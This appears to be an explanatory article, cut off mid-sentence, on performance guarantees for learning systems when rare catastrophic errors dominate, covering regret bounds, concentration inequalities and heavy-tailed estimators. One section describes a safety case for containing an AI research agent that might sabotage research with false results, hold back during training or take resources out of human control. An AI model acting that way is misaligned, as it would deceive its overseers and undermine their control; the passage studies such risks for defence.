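# Performance guarantees for learning systems when rare, very costly errors dominate

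## Averages, worst cases and rare costly errors

A learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For example, a spam filter learns from messages that people have labelled, and a driverless car learns in part from recorded driving. Nobody can check such a system on every input it will meet, so developers and theorists look for performance guarantees, which are mathematical statements of how well the system will do on new inputs under stated assumptions.

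Most of these guarantees are about averages, for example that the average error on new data is small, or that the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system gains experience. Such guarantees suit many uses, but not those where one error in a million can outweigh the gains from all the good decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm.

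### Loss, expected loss and independent draws

The loss of a decision is its cost, written as a number. A gain is a reward, and a loss is just a negative reward. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss when a predictor f receives the input x and the true outcome turns out to be y. For a spam filter the loss might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average over everything that could come up, with each case weighted by its probability:

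L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody knows those probabilities. A developer has only a sample and the standard assumption that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This means that one draw does not change the odds of the next, and the odds stay the same over time. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, if an event has probability p at each decision, the chance that it never happens in T decisions is (1 − p)^T.

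An average-case guarantee is a bound on the expected loss, or on the loss averaged over many decisions. A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds for every input in a stated set S, however unlikely the input:

ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ B for every (x, y) in S

A worst-case guarantee does not depend on probability, which makes it much stronger than a guarantee about averages and much harder to obtain for a system that learned its behaviour from examples.

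### One catastrophe in a million decisions

Suppose that a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, each worth 1. Each decision also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, which costs 5,000,000, and the decisions are independent of one another. By the usual measure this is a superb system, since it is right 99.9999% of the time. Its expected total is nevertheless

1,000,000 − 1,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × 5,000,000 = −4,000,000

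or a loss of 4 per decision. The average hides a wide spread, because the number of catastrophes varies from one deployment to the next:

| Catastrophes in 1,000,000 decisions | Share of deployments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | +1,000,000 |
| One | 36.8% | −4,000,000 |
| Two | 18.4% | −9,000,000 |
| Three or more | 8.0% | −14,000,000 or worse |

The probability in the first row is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, which is almost exactly e^−1. If a hundred firms each ran the system for a million decisions, about 37 of them would see no errors and a profit of a million, and they could not tell from their own data that the system loses money on average.

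The system breaks even when the expected loss from catastrophes equals 1 per decision, which happens at a catastrophe rate of 1/5,000,000, or 2 in 10 million. Its accuracy would have to rise from 99.9999% to 99.99998%, a difference too small to detect with most test sets. Even then, about 18% of deployments would have at least one catastrophe and end at −4,000,000 or below. An owner who could not survive that loss would need a catastrophe rate far below break-even.

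A product recommender might also make a million decisions worth 1 each, but err a hundred times as often, once in 10,000, where each bad suggestion loses 10 in goodwill. It makes about a hundred errors and still ends near 999,000, so its owner has nothing to worry about even though it is less accurate than the first system. For a driverless car or a surgical robot, a single error of the wrong sort is too many. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) draws a similar distinction between systems that only make recommendations to a human user, which usually have limited potential for harm, and systems that control machinery directly, where people may have no chance to correct the harm. The distinction is rough, because a recommendation about a drug dose can kill, and what matters in the end is the size of the largest loss relative to the total gain.

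### Bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ

The arithmetic above took the catastrophe rate as known. In practice someone has to infer the expected loss from a sample, and samples can be unlucky. Guarantees therefore usually come with a small number δ, the probability that the sample misleads: the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A standard example follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which Foster and Rakhlin use throughout. If every loss lies between a and b, and nobody used the T examples to choose f, then with probability at least 1 − δ

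L(f) ≤ (average loss on the T examples) + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2T))

The second term is the margin for an unlucky sample. It shrinks as the sample grows, but it is proportional to b − a, the difference between the best and worst possible loss. For a filter whose losses are 0 and 1, a million examples and δ = 5% give a margin of only about 0.0012. In the running example the range is 5,000,000, so the same million examples give a margin of about 6,100 per decision, far too wide to tell whether the system gains 1 per decision or loses 4. A tester would need about 37 trillion examples to bring the margin down to 1.

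Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million only about doubles the margin, because δ enters through a logarithm. The margin is wide mainly because the losses have such a large range. Bernstein's inequality, also in Foster and Rakhlin, reduces the effect of the range by putting the standard deviation of the losses in the leading term and the range in a term that shrinks faster. The standard deviation here is about 5,000 per decision, and the margin falls to about 17, which is much narrower but still too wide to separate a gain of 1 from a loss of 4. The tester would also have to know the standard deviation, which depends on the catastrophe rate that is in doubt.

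### Learning while deciding

Many systems go on learning after their release. In online learning, the examples arrive one at a time and the learner must decide on each before it sees the next. The horizon T is the number of decisions over which its performance counts. Theorists often drop the assumption of independent draws here and allow any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary picked. No bound on the total loss itself is then possible, since the sequence may be hopeless for everyone. They bound the regret instead, which is how much worse the learner does in total than a stated reference policy, here the best single rule f in some class F:

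Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(f_t(x_t), y_t) − min over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(x_t), y_t)

where f_t is the rule that the learner uses at decision t and both sums run from 1 to T. The usual aim is sublinear regret: the total may grow, but more slowly than T, so that regret per decision goes to zero.

Exponential weights, a well-known method, assigns weights to N candidate rules and shifts weight towards those that have done well. When losses lie between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin show that its regret over T decisions is at most √(T ln N / 2). With ten candidate rules and a million decisions, the bound is about 1,073, or roughly a thousandth per decision. When losses span the range of the running example instead, the bound becomes 1,073 × 5,000,000, which allows 1,073 catastrophes in the million decisions. The theorem still holds, and regret per decision still goes to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues note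 more generally that a learner can achieve sublinear regret while making any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as its average regret eventually falls towards zero.

Another difficulty arises when the learner sees only the result of the action it took. A doctor who prescribes one treatment, for example, does not learn how the patient would have fared on another. The learner then has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration methods pick actions at random or assume that untried ones are good, and so make no attempt to avoid dangerous ones. A learner that explores this way may lose some points in a video game, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground.

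### When the odds change and when losses have no ceiling

A guarantee for independent draws from one distribution lapses when the distribution changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used for training or testing and those met in use. With p₀ for the first distribution and p₁ for the second, the trouble is that

E over p₀ of ℓ(f(x), y) ≠ E over p₁ of ℓ(f(x), y)

in general, while all the evidence comes from p₀. Amodei and colleagues give the case of a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings: on noisy speech it does very badly, and often reports high confidence in its wrong answers.

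Rare catastrophes make the average unusually sensitive to distribution shift. Suppose each ordinary decision gains 1 unit and each dangerous input loses 5 million. If dangerous inputs turn up once in 10 million decisions in testing, the expected total over a million decisions is +500,000. If they turn up once in a million in use, the expected total is −4,000,000. A change in fewer than one input in a million has turned an expected gain into a much larger expected loss.

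The running example has at least a fixed cost for each catastrophe. Real accidents range from a dented bumper to a pile-up, and often no clear ceiling exists. Statisticians describe such losses with heavy-tailed distributions. By the definition in *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013), a random loss X has a heavy (right) tail when

E[e^(tX)] = ∞ for every t > 0

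The factor e^(tX) grows exponentially with the loss, so its average can stay finite only if the probability of large losses falls at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that probability falls more slowly. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, explains that samples from such a distribution often differ by orders of magnitude, and that the variance or even the mean may be infinite. If the mean is infinite, an average-case guarantee has no finite quantity to bound.

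Any loss with a maximum is light-tailed by this definition, including the loss in the running example, which is capped at 5,000,000. The example is hard because the large loss is rare. When losses are heavy-tailed, it is also uncertain how large they can be, and this uncertainty calls for different remedies than rarity does.

### Two senses of catastrophe

A catastrophe is an error that later good decisions cannot make up for. Researchers use the word both for an enormous negative reward and for a "trap", a state with poor rewards that the system can never leave. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) mentions both meanings.

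In the first sense, a catastrophe is a finite loss, and the system keeps running afterwards, with later gains and losses still counted. The loss may be huge, and theorists often let it grow without limit. In the running example, which is of this kind, one catastrophe cancels the gains from 5,000,000 good decisions, so the system cannot recover the loss within a horizon of 1,000,000 decisions.

In the second sense, the damage comes from what an error makes impossible afterwards. If a catastrophe in the example causes no direct loss but permanently ends the deployment, the system earns about 632,000 on average over a million decisions. Its expected total never rises above 1,000,000, however large T becomes, because the system will almost surely stop at some point. A cautious policy that earned half as much per decision but never stopped would eventually overtake it, so regret against that policy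 grows in proportion to T, even though the reward for each decision is bounded.

The two senses often coincide. A fatal crash, for example, is both immensely costly and irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) informally describes catastrophes as errors that immediately ruin the whole attempt. If the first catastrophe in the running example both costs 5,000,000 and ends the deployment, the expected total is about −2.5 million. This is better than −4 million only because a system that has stopped cannot cause a second catastrophe.

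A 2016 definition covers both senses without assigning a loss to either. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, and the accompanying formal model of learning counts a single catastrophe in use as outright failure. Under this definition, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole horizon, rather than the expected total. In the running example, that chance is 63%. No real car or surgeon is certain to avoid every catastrophe, so somebody still has to decide what chance is acceptable.

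Whoever gives a guarantee for a system of this kind, or has to decide whether to rely on one, needs answers to the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. Can one error, or a few, cost more than all the good decisions gain? If not, an average-case guarantee may well be enough.
2. Where the average still matters, does the estimate of it survive heavy-tailed losses?
3. Where the average is not enough, what should the guarantee bound instead? Candidates include the average loss over the worst share of outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) and a total regret that itself goes to zero as the horizon grows (subconstant regret).
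4. How low a failure rate can testing without a single failure support, and can anyone estimate a lower rate by indirect means?
5. Has anyone searched for the inputs that cause catastrophes, and does training on them help?
6. If the system keeps learning in use, can it ask a supervisor about an unfamiliar situation, or decline to act?
7. Which assumptions does the guarantee need, and who has checked them against the conditions in which the system will work?

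## Checking whether an average-case guarantee is enough

An average-case guarantee is enough when no small group of decisions can change the total value much and the system can recover from the errors it makes while learning. One can check this by putting the actual figures into the bound and comparing the shortfall it allows with the total value at stake.

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a version of this test for systems that keep learning while in use. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that they care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

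### The low-stakes condition

Suppose a system makes T decisions and gives the output y_t at decision t. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of everything that results if the system outputs y at decision t and an aligned model, one that does what people intend, makes every decision after that. Let ρ be the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two outputs. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from what happened. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate Christiano's condition as follows: the system's total value should fall short of an aligned model's by at most

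O(ρk√T)

and ρk should be small relative to the total value at stake. The O hides a constant factor, which the examples below set to 1.

Because U_t counts all later consequences, ρ can be huge even when the immediate loss is zero. A system that could corrupt its own training, or take resources out of human control, would have an enormous ρ because retraining could not undo the damage. The delay k is also easy to underestimate. If 10,000 copies of a model each make one decision a minute and the developer retrains once a day, k is 14.4 million.

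Christiano's argument that a system can meet this bound replaces the aligned model's decisions with the system's one at a time. Take k = 1, and write y*_t for what the aligned model would output at decision t. If the aligned model makes every decision, the expected total is U_1(y*_1). If the system makes every decision, it is U_T(y_T). In between are mixed cases, where the system makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. The value of such a case is U_t(y_t), by definition. It is also U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}), because the aligned model takes over at decision t + 1 under either description. In expectation, therefore,

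U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)

and when the differences are added up, everything cancels except the two ends:

U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T) = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

where the sum runs from 1 to T. Each term on the right compares two outputs for the same input, and none exceeds ρ. A question about long histories, in which early decisions shape later ones, has become an ordinary problem in online learning with T rounds and losses in a range of ρ.

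The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss is convex in the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that the method cannot get stuck above the lowest point) and the aligned model stays fixed, gradient descent has a regret of O(ρk√T). Distribution shift needs no separate treatment. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, and its errors in the meantime do little harm because each decision matters little.

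The theorem assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Christiano acknowledges this but expects a similar bound to hold. He argues that when gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, it limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the comparison should be with the best model that training can find. Anyone who proposes a method for training aligned models must also explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation provides most of what is needed to prove the regret bound. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and he said he would revise his view if later ones were not.

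He also concedes that nobody can compute U_t exactly, since the merits of a decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. The realistic aim is to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. All this is a reasonable case for optimism but not a proof, so anyone who applies the bound to a neural network should treat the resulting figures as a best case.

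### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose each decision is worth 1, the delay k is 100 and the horizon T is 10^8, so the whole deployment is worth 10^8. If one decision can change the total by at most 1, the permitted gap is

1 × 100 × √(10^8) = 10^6

or 1% of the total, which most owners could accept. If one decision can change the total by a million, the gap is 10^12, or 10,000 times what the deployment is worth. That bound is vacuous, since a system that squandered the entire value of the deployment would still satisfy it.

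More decisions help because the gap grows with √T, while the value grows with T. The gap falls below the total value once T exceeds (ρk)², which is 10^4 when ρ is 1 and 10^16 when ρ is a million. At one decision a second, 10^8 decisions take about three years and 10^16 take more than 300 million years. Even if faster retraining reduced k to 1, T would still have to exceed 10^12 when ρ is a million, which would take about 32,000 years.

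The running example fails this check. Its ρ is about 5,000,000, so even with k = 1 the guarantee allows a gap of 5 × 10^9 over a million decisions, which is 5,000 times the most the system could earn.

The required horizon grows with the square of ρ, so limiting the damage one decision can do is usually better than waiting for more decisions. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, take this approach. They sketch a safety case for a language-model agent that does AI research inside the company that developed it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

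In their design, one copy of the model answers developers' questions but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors the conversations. Another copy does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The isolation limits what one action can do, which makes ρ smaller, and the resets limit how many coordinated actions can add up.

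Buhl and colleagues think this setting is plausibly low-stakes, provided that the datacentre is secure and the system is not extremely superhuman. Their case also needs a ceiling on the error rate, which they hope to get from debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. This requires that the model does not hold back during training, that neither debater can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and that the human judgements are reliable enough. They do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Their reasons for calling the setting low-stakes are also qualitative and give no figure for ρ. If developers used a single false result in designing the company's next model, the damage could be far greater than any done inside the datacentre.

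A system with a small ρ can still do harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must be made in tiny steps over thousands of days. No single decision matters much, but the situation can still gradually deteriorate if people do not understand what the AI systems are doing. The regret bound does not prevent this, because it applies only to the loss that people measure and train on. If each decision in the first case above also did 0.5 of harm that nobody noticed, the measured gap would stay within 1% while the deployment lost half its value. Retraining would not help, since the training signal would not include the harm. This is why Christiano thinks finding a good objective is the main problem left once stakes are low.

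### Estimating the average from a sample

Many guarantees come from a fixed test sample, with no further learning, and they can be checked the same way, by comparing the margin of error with the gain per decision. In the running example, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of about 6,100 per decision on one side of the sample average, from a million decisions at 95% confidence. For a margin on both sides, ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula, which widens the margin to about 6,800, against a gain of 1. A tester would need about 5 × 10^13 decisions to reduce it to 1. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that any two of the sample size n, the margin ε and the error probability δ determine the third. If the tester sets the margin to 1 with a million decisions and solves for δ, the answer is almost exactly 2, which is useless as a bound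 because a probability can't exceed 1.

The margin is so wide because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution within the range, including one where the system loses 5,000,000 on half of its decisions. Bernstein's inequality, written out for both sides, is

ε = √(2ν ln(2/δ) / n) + b ln(2/δ) / (3n)

where ν is the variance of the losses, about 2.5 × 10^7 in the running example, and b is the furthest a loss can lie from the mean. The one-sided margin of 17 becomes about 20, of which 14 comes from the variance and 6 from the range. A margin of 1 takes about 2 × 10^8 decisions, more than 200,000 times fewer than with Hoeffding's inequality. This is a large saving, but a tester who ran those decisions in the real world would expect about 200 catastrophes along the way, at a cost of a billion.

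The saving also depends on knowing the variance, which here is almost exactly 2.5 × 10^13 times the catastrophe rate, so anyone who knew it would not need the test. (If the variance is infinite, as it can be for heavy-tailed losses, the inequality gives no bound at all.)

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, get round the "unobservable variance" by using the variance of the sample, V, in its place. For losses with range R, their upper margin is

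ε = √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

In the 37% of million-decision samples without a catastrophe, every decision gained 1, so V is zero, although the true variance is 25 million. The first term vanishes and the range alone sets the margin, at about 43 per decision. This is far smaller than Hoeffding's 6,800 because the remaining term shrinks as 1/n, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks as 1/√n. But it is still more than twice the margin for a known variance, and 43 times the gain. A sample without a catastrophe contains no information about how bad the rare losses are, so the bound has to use the worst possible loss. If the sample contains one catastrophe, the average loss rises from −1 to 4 and the margin widens to about 57.

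Maurer and Pontil also suggest choosing between candidate rules by adding to each rule's average loss a penalty proportional to √(V/n), where V is the rule's sample variance and n is the sample size. They describe conditions under which this works better than choosing by average loss alone, for instance when the best rule has no variance. When catastrophes are rare, the penalty can mislead, because a rule whose catastrophe has not happened yet shows no variance in the sample and gets no penalty.

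All these calculations assume independent draws. An exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* is to construct dependent variables whose average never approaches its expected value. One solution is to flip a fair coin once and copy the result n times, so that the average is always 0 or 1 although its expected value is 1/2. Similarly, a million test drives with the same undetected software fault may be closer to one observation than to a million independent ones.

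### Regret bounds that assume errors can be undone

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a test sample, each decision affects the next because the learner's action changes the situation it faces afterwards. Theorists model this with a Markov decision process, which consists of S states, A actions and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and reward from the current state and action alone. Many algorithms have sublinear regret in such processes, but the proofs need some assumption that rules out traps.

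Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, describe a process with three states and two actions. From the starting state, one action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The learner can never leave either state. If it knows everything except which action leads where, and both possibilities are equally likely, it has no evidence to guide its first choice and can't use anything it learns afterwards. Any algorithm therefore picks hell with probability 1/2, so its expected regret over T decisions is at least T/2, or half a million when T is a million.

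Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner risks a large loss whether or not it tries the action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in general. The low-stakes bound doesn't help either, because the first choice changes the total by about T. This makes ρ about T, so ρ√T exceeds the total value whenever the horizon is longer than one decision.

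A positive result therefore needs something extra, such as prior knowledge of what is safe or a mentor the learner can ask. In their 2025 work on irreversible errors, Plaut and colleagues observe that most theorists instead assume the learner can recover from any error. They add that this assumption takes several forms, some easy to miss.

Periodic resets are the most visible form. The learner works in episodes of H steps, and the process returns to a starting state after each episode. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With episodes of 10 steps, Heaven or Hell becomes easy, since a wrong first choice adds at most 10 to the regret and the learner then knows which action to take. Resets also appear in work on continuous learning. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*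 (2023) studies learning from a single stream of experience, but gives the learner an action that returns it to a random starting state.

Resets are realistic in a simulator or a board game. Osband and Van Roy suggest that for many other problems a designer can impose an artificial episode, such as one day for the production levels of a power plant. This may be a sensible way to plan production, but starting a new episode does not repair a turbine that the learner wrecked the day before.

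Other theorists do without resets and assume that the process is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A crash then only delays the learner. The diameter D is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. UCRL2, an algorithm Jaksch and colleagues introduced in 2010, keeps a set of processes that fit the data so far and acts as though the most favourable of them were the true one. It therefore explores whatever might turn out well, which is reasonable only if it can get back.

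Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, give UCRL2's original regret bound as DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. They show that a version of the algorithm achieves √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Suppose there are S = 3 states, A = 2 actions and T = 1,000,000 decisions, with Γ = 3. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the original bound exceeds the total possible reward once D passes about 236, and the improved one does so once D passes about 55,000. Some dependence on D is unavoidable, because any algorithm's regret has a lower bound of order √(DSAT), cited by Liu and Su (2020) in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*. In a process with a trap, D is infinite and neither upper bound applies.

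Later work either keeps the assumption or gets a weaker guarantee without it. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still requires a communicating process, and its simple upper limit on the constant in the regret lower bound grows with the cube of D. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) allows for states that the learner may be unable to reach. In its example, the best long-run average reward is 1 if a parameter ε is positive, however small, and 1/2 if it is zero. When ε is positive, the diameter is 1/ε, so the learner may have to search for a very long time to find out which case it is in. In this setting, no efficient algorithm without prior knowledge can achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with T.

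For environments more general than Markov decision processes, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) makes the assumption explicit and calls it recoverability. It means a learner can switch to the optimal policy at any time and still obtain most of the value. How demanding this is depends on how the learner discounts future rewards. Under the common geometric discount, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery over time.

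Research on imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert, quantifies recoverability. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) assumes that the expert loses at most a constant u from a single deviation, and gives a car crash as an example of what a small u excludes. The constant u is close to Christiano's ρ, since both measure the harm from one bad decision when a competent policy makes all the later ones. Anyone who can estimate either number for a real system can calculate whether the average-case bound is informative.

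The least visible form of the assumption is in the definition of regret. Liu and Su study learners that never restart, for which they say there is "no reliable recovery". Their measure is

Regret_γ(T) = Σ (1 − γ) V*(s_h) − Σ r_h

where r_h is the reward at step h, γ is the discount factor and V*(s_h) is the best discounted total that any policy could obtain from the state s_h. The states s_h are the ones the learner itself reached. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that picks hell has a regret of at most 1 from its first step. After that the best achievable reward is 0, the learner receives 0, and its regret stops growing. Over a million decisions the measure records a regret of at most 1, although the learner has lost almost a million.

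Liu and Su chose this measure because a learner with little time left should not be penalised for staying out of a better region that it could reach only by a long route with low rewards. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) notes that this kind of regret should also be smaller than regret that scores the learner's current policy at each step, because the policy improves over time, and so should be easier to control. But a bound on this measure does not show that the learner avoids catastrophes.

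*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) calls the missing quantity expected state regret, the difference between the value of the state the learner has reached and the value of the state an optimal policy would have reached by the same time. In one of its examples, the learner ends up in the worse of two states. After one more period, it takes the same action as an optimal policy at every step but still falls another 0.5 behind each period, forever.

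## Estimating average loss when losses are heavy-tailed

Every margin in the last section depended on the largest possible loss or on the variance, and heavy-tailed losses may have no useful limit on either. It is still possible to estimate the average under a weaker condition, namely that

E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ u

for some ε above 0 and at most 1, where X is the loss from one decision and u is a known number. (Here ε is part of the order of a moment, not a margin of error.) At ε = 1 the condition amounts to a finite variance, and smaller values of ε allow heavier tails. If, for example, the chance of a loss above x is x^(−1.5) for every x ≥ 1, the mean loss is 3 but the variance is infinite, and the condition holds only for ε below 0.5.

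### Why the sample mean is unreliable

The obvious estimate of the expected loss is the average of n observed losses. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, work out how far it can stray from the true mean μ. Let v be a bound on the central moment E|X − μ|^(1+ε). With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean exceeds μ by at most

(3v / (δ n^ε))^(1/(1+ε))

When ε = 1, this is √(3v/(δn)), so the margin grows as 1/√δ. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million makes the margin about 224 times as wide, whereas Hoeffding's margin about doubles.

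A tighter proof would not remove this weakness of the sample mean. Bubeck and colleagues construct a distribution in which the value is nearly always 0 but very occasionally enormous. A single enormous value among the n draws pushes the average beyond the margin, and the chance of drawing one falls only slowly as the margin widens. Losses in the running example follow the same pattern.

### Three robust estimators

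With a different estimator, the margin grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The simplest is the truncated mean, which throws out the largest values. For the t-th observation, the statistician computes a threshold

B_t = (ut / ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε))

and replaces the observation with 0 if its absolute value is above B_t. The estimate is the average of all n values, including the zeros. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds μ by at most

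4u^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

Discarding large values biases the estimate, but by no more than u/B_t^ε per observation. The remaining values have a known range, so Bernstein's inequality applies. A higher threshold reduces the bias but widens the Bernstein margin, and B_t balances the two. One drawback is that adding the same constant to every loss can change which observations remain, because the truncation centres on zero.

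The median-of-means avoids this. The statistician splits the data into k blocks of equal size, where k is about 8 ln(1/δ) + 1, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. This exceeds μ by at most

(12v)^(1/(1+ε)) × (16(ln(1/δ) + 1/8)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof takes two steps. By the weak bound for the sample mean, any one block average is too high by more than the margin with probability at most 1/4. The median is too high only if at least half of the blocks are, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of that at no more than e^(−k/8). A few extreme values can therefore spoil a few blocks without moving the median.

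Catoni's estimator reduces the weight of extreme values gradually. It uses an increasing function ψ that satisfies

−ln(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ ln(1 + x + x²/2)

Near zero ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary deviations count in full, while for large x it grows no faster than a logarithm. The estimate is the number m that solves

Σ ψ(α(X_i − m)) = 0

where α is close to √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nv)) for large n. If n is at least 4 ln(1/δ), the estimate exceeds μ by at most 2√(v ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the narrowest of the three margins, but it requires a finite variance and a known bound v on it. The same bounds hold for errors in the other direction.

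In general, no estimator can improve on the median-of-means guarantee by more than a constant factor. Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024) give the lower bound in *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*: for every estimator, sample size and δ, some distribution makes the error at least a constant fraction of the median-of-means bound with probability δ. Whichever estimator is used, halving the guaranteed margin therefore takes about 4 times as much data when ε = 1 and 2,048 times as much when ε = 0.1.

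### The running example again

A tester can also apply these estimators to the running example, where the variance is about 2.5 × 10^7. The table gives the margins for a million decisions and each method's estimate at δ = 5% from a sample with exactly one catastrophe. Estimates are gains per decision, and the true value is −4.

| Estimator | Margin, δ = 5% | Margin, δ = one in a million | Estimate with one catastrophe |
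|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 39 | 8,660 | −4 |
| Truncated mean | 35 | 74 | +1 |
| Median-of-means | 122 | 259 | +1 |
| Catoni's estimator | 17 | 37 | −2.8 |

The median-of-means estimator splits the decisions into 24 blocks of about 41,700 each. The block with the catastrophe averages about −119 and the other 23 average exactly +1, so the median is +1. The estimate would change only if at least 12 blocks contained a catastrophe, which has a probability below one in ten billion. The tester would therefore almost certainly get +1 for this system, the same estimate as for a system that never causes a catastrophe.

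The truncated mean fails because its threshold reaches only about 2.9 million by the last decision, so it discards every catastrophe. Catoni's estimator, with the widest ψ that the definition allows, counts the catastrophe as a loss of about 3.8 million instead of 5 million. The sample mean is exactly right in this sample, but only by luck, since it would be +1 with no catastrophe and −9 with two.

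None of this violates a guarantee. The standard deviation is about 5,000 per decision, so the standard error of an average over a million decisions is 5,000/√1,000,000 = 5. An estimate of +1 is wrong by one standard error, well within the margin of 122. Robust estimators limit the error relative to the spread of the losses, and here the spread is so much larger than the typical gain that an error within that limit reverses the sign of the estimate.

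More data eventually helps. Once each block holds about 700,000 decisions (17 million in total), about half of the blocks contain a catastrophe and the median starts to change. Guaranteeing a margin of 1 takes about 15 billion decisions with the median-of-means and 300 million with Catoni's estimator. Extreme value theory models the tail rather than the average, by extrapolating from the largest losses seen so far.

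### Choosing between actions with heavy-tailed rewards

Bubeck and colleagues developed these bounds for multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K actions and receives a random reward from that action's fixed but unknown distribution. Their algorithm, Robust UCB, computes for each action a robust estimate of its mean plus a margin, and picks the action with the highest sum. If action i has an expected reward Δ_i below the best action's, the regret over T decisions is at most

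Σ [2c (v/Δ_i)^(1/ε) ln T + 5Δ_i]

where the sum runs over the inferior actions and c is a constant that depends on the estimator. With finite variance (ε = 1) the leading term is of order (ln T)/Δ_i, the same as for rewards with a known range. Heavy tails therefore cost nothing in the order of growth, as long as the variance is finite and the learner uses a suitable estimator.

With infinite variance the regret still grows as ln T, but the gap Δ_i now enters as (1/Δ_i)^(1/ε). For a gap of 0.1 this factor is 10 when ε = 1 and 10 billion when ε = 0.1, so the logarithmic bound is useless for any realistic horizon. A second bound, which holds whatever the gaps are, grows as

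T^(1/(1+ε))

if one leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of actions. For a million decisions this is 1,000 when ε = 1, 10,000 when ε = 0.5 and about 285,000 when ε = 0.1. If expected rewards differ by at most 1, the regret can't exceed a million anyway, so in the last case the guarantee allows more than a quarter of the worst possible shortfall.

Bubeck and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same power of T, using cases where payoffs are rare and large. With two actions, a million decisions and ε = 1, one action yields a payoff of about 354 with probability eight in a million, and the other yields the same payoff with probability four in a million. A learner that always chose the same action would see only a handful of payoffs, too few to tell reliably which action it had picked.

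Some limit on the tails is necessary. Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen (2021), in *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, point out that without any restriction on the reward distributions, the lower bound on regret is infinite. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution P departs from another distribution Q:

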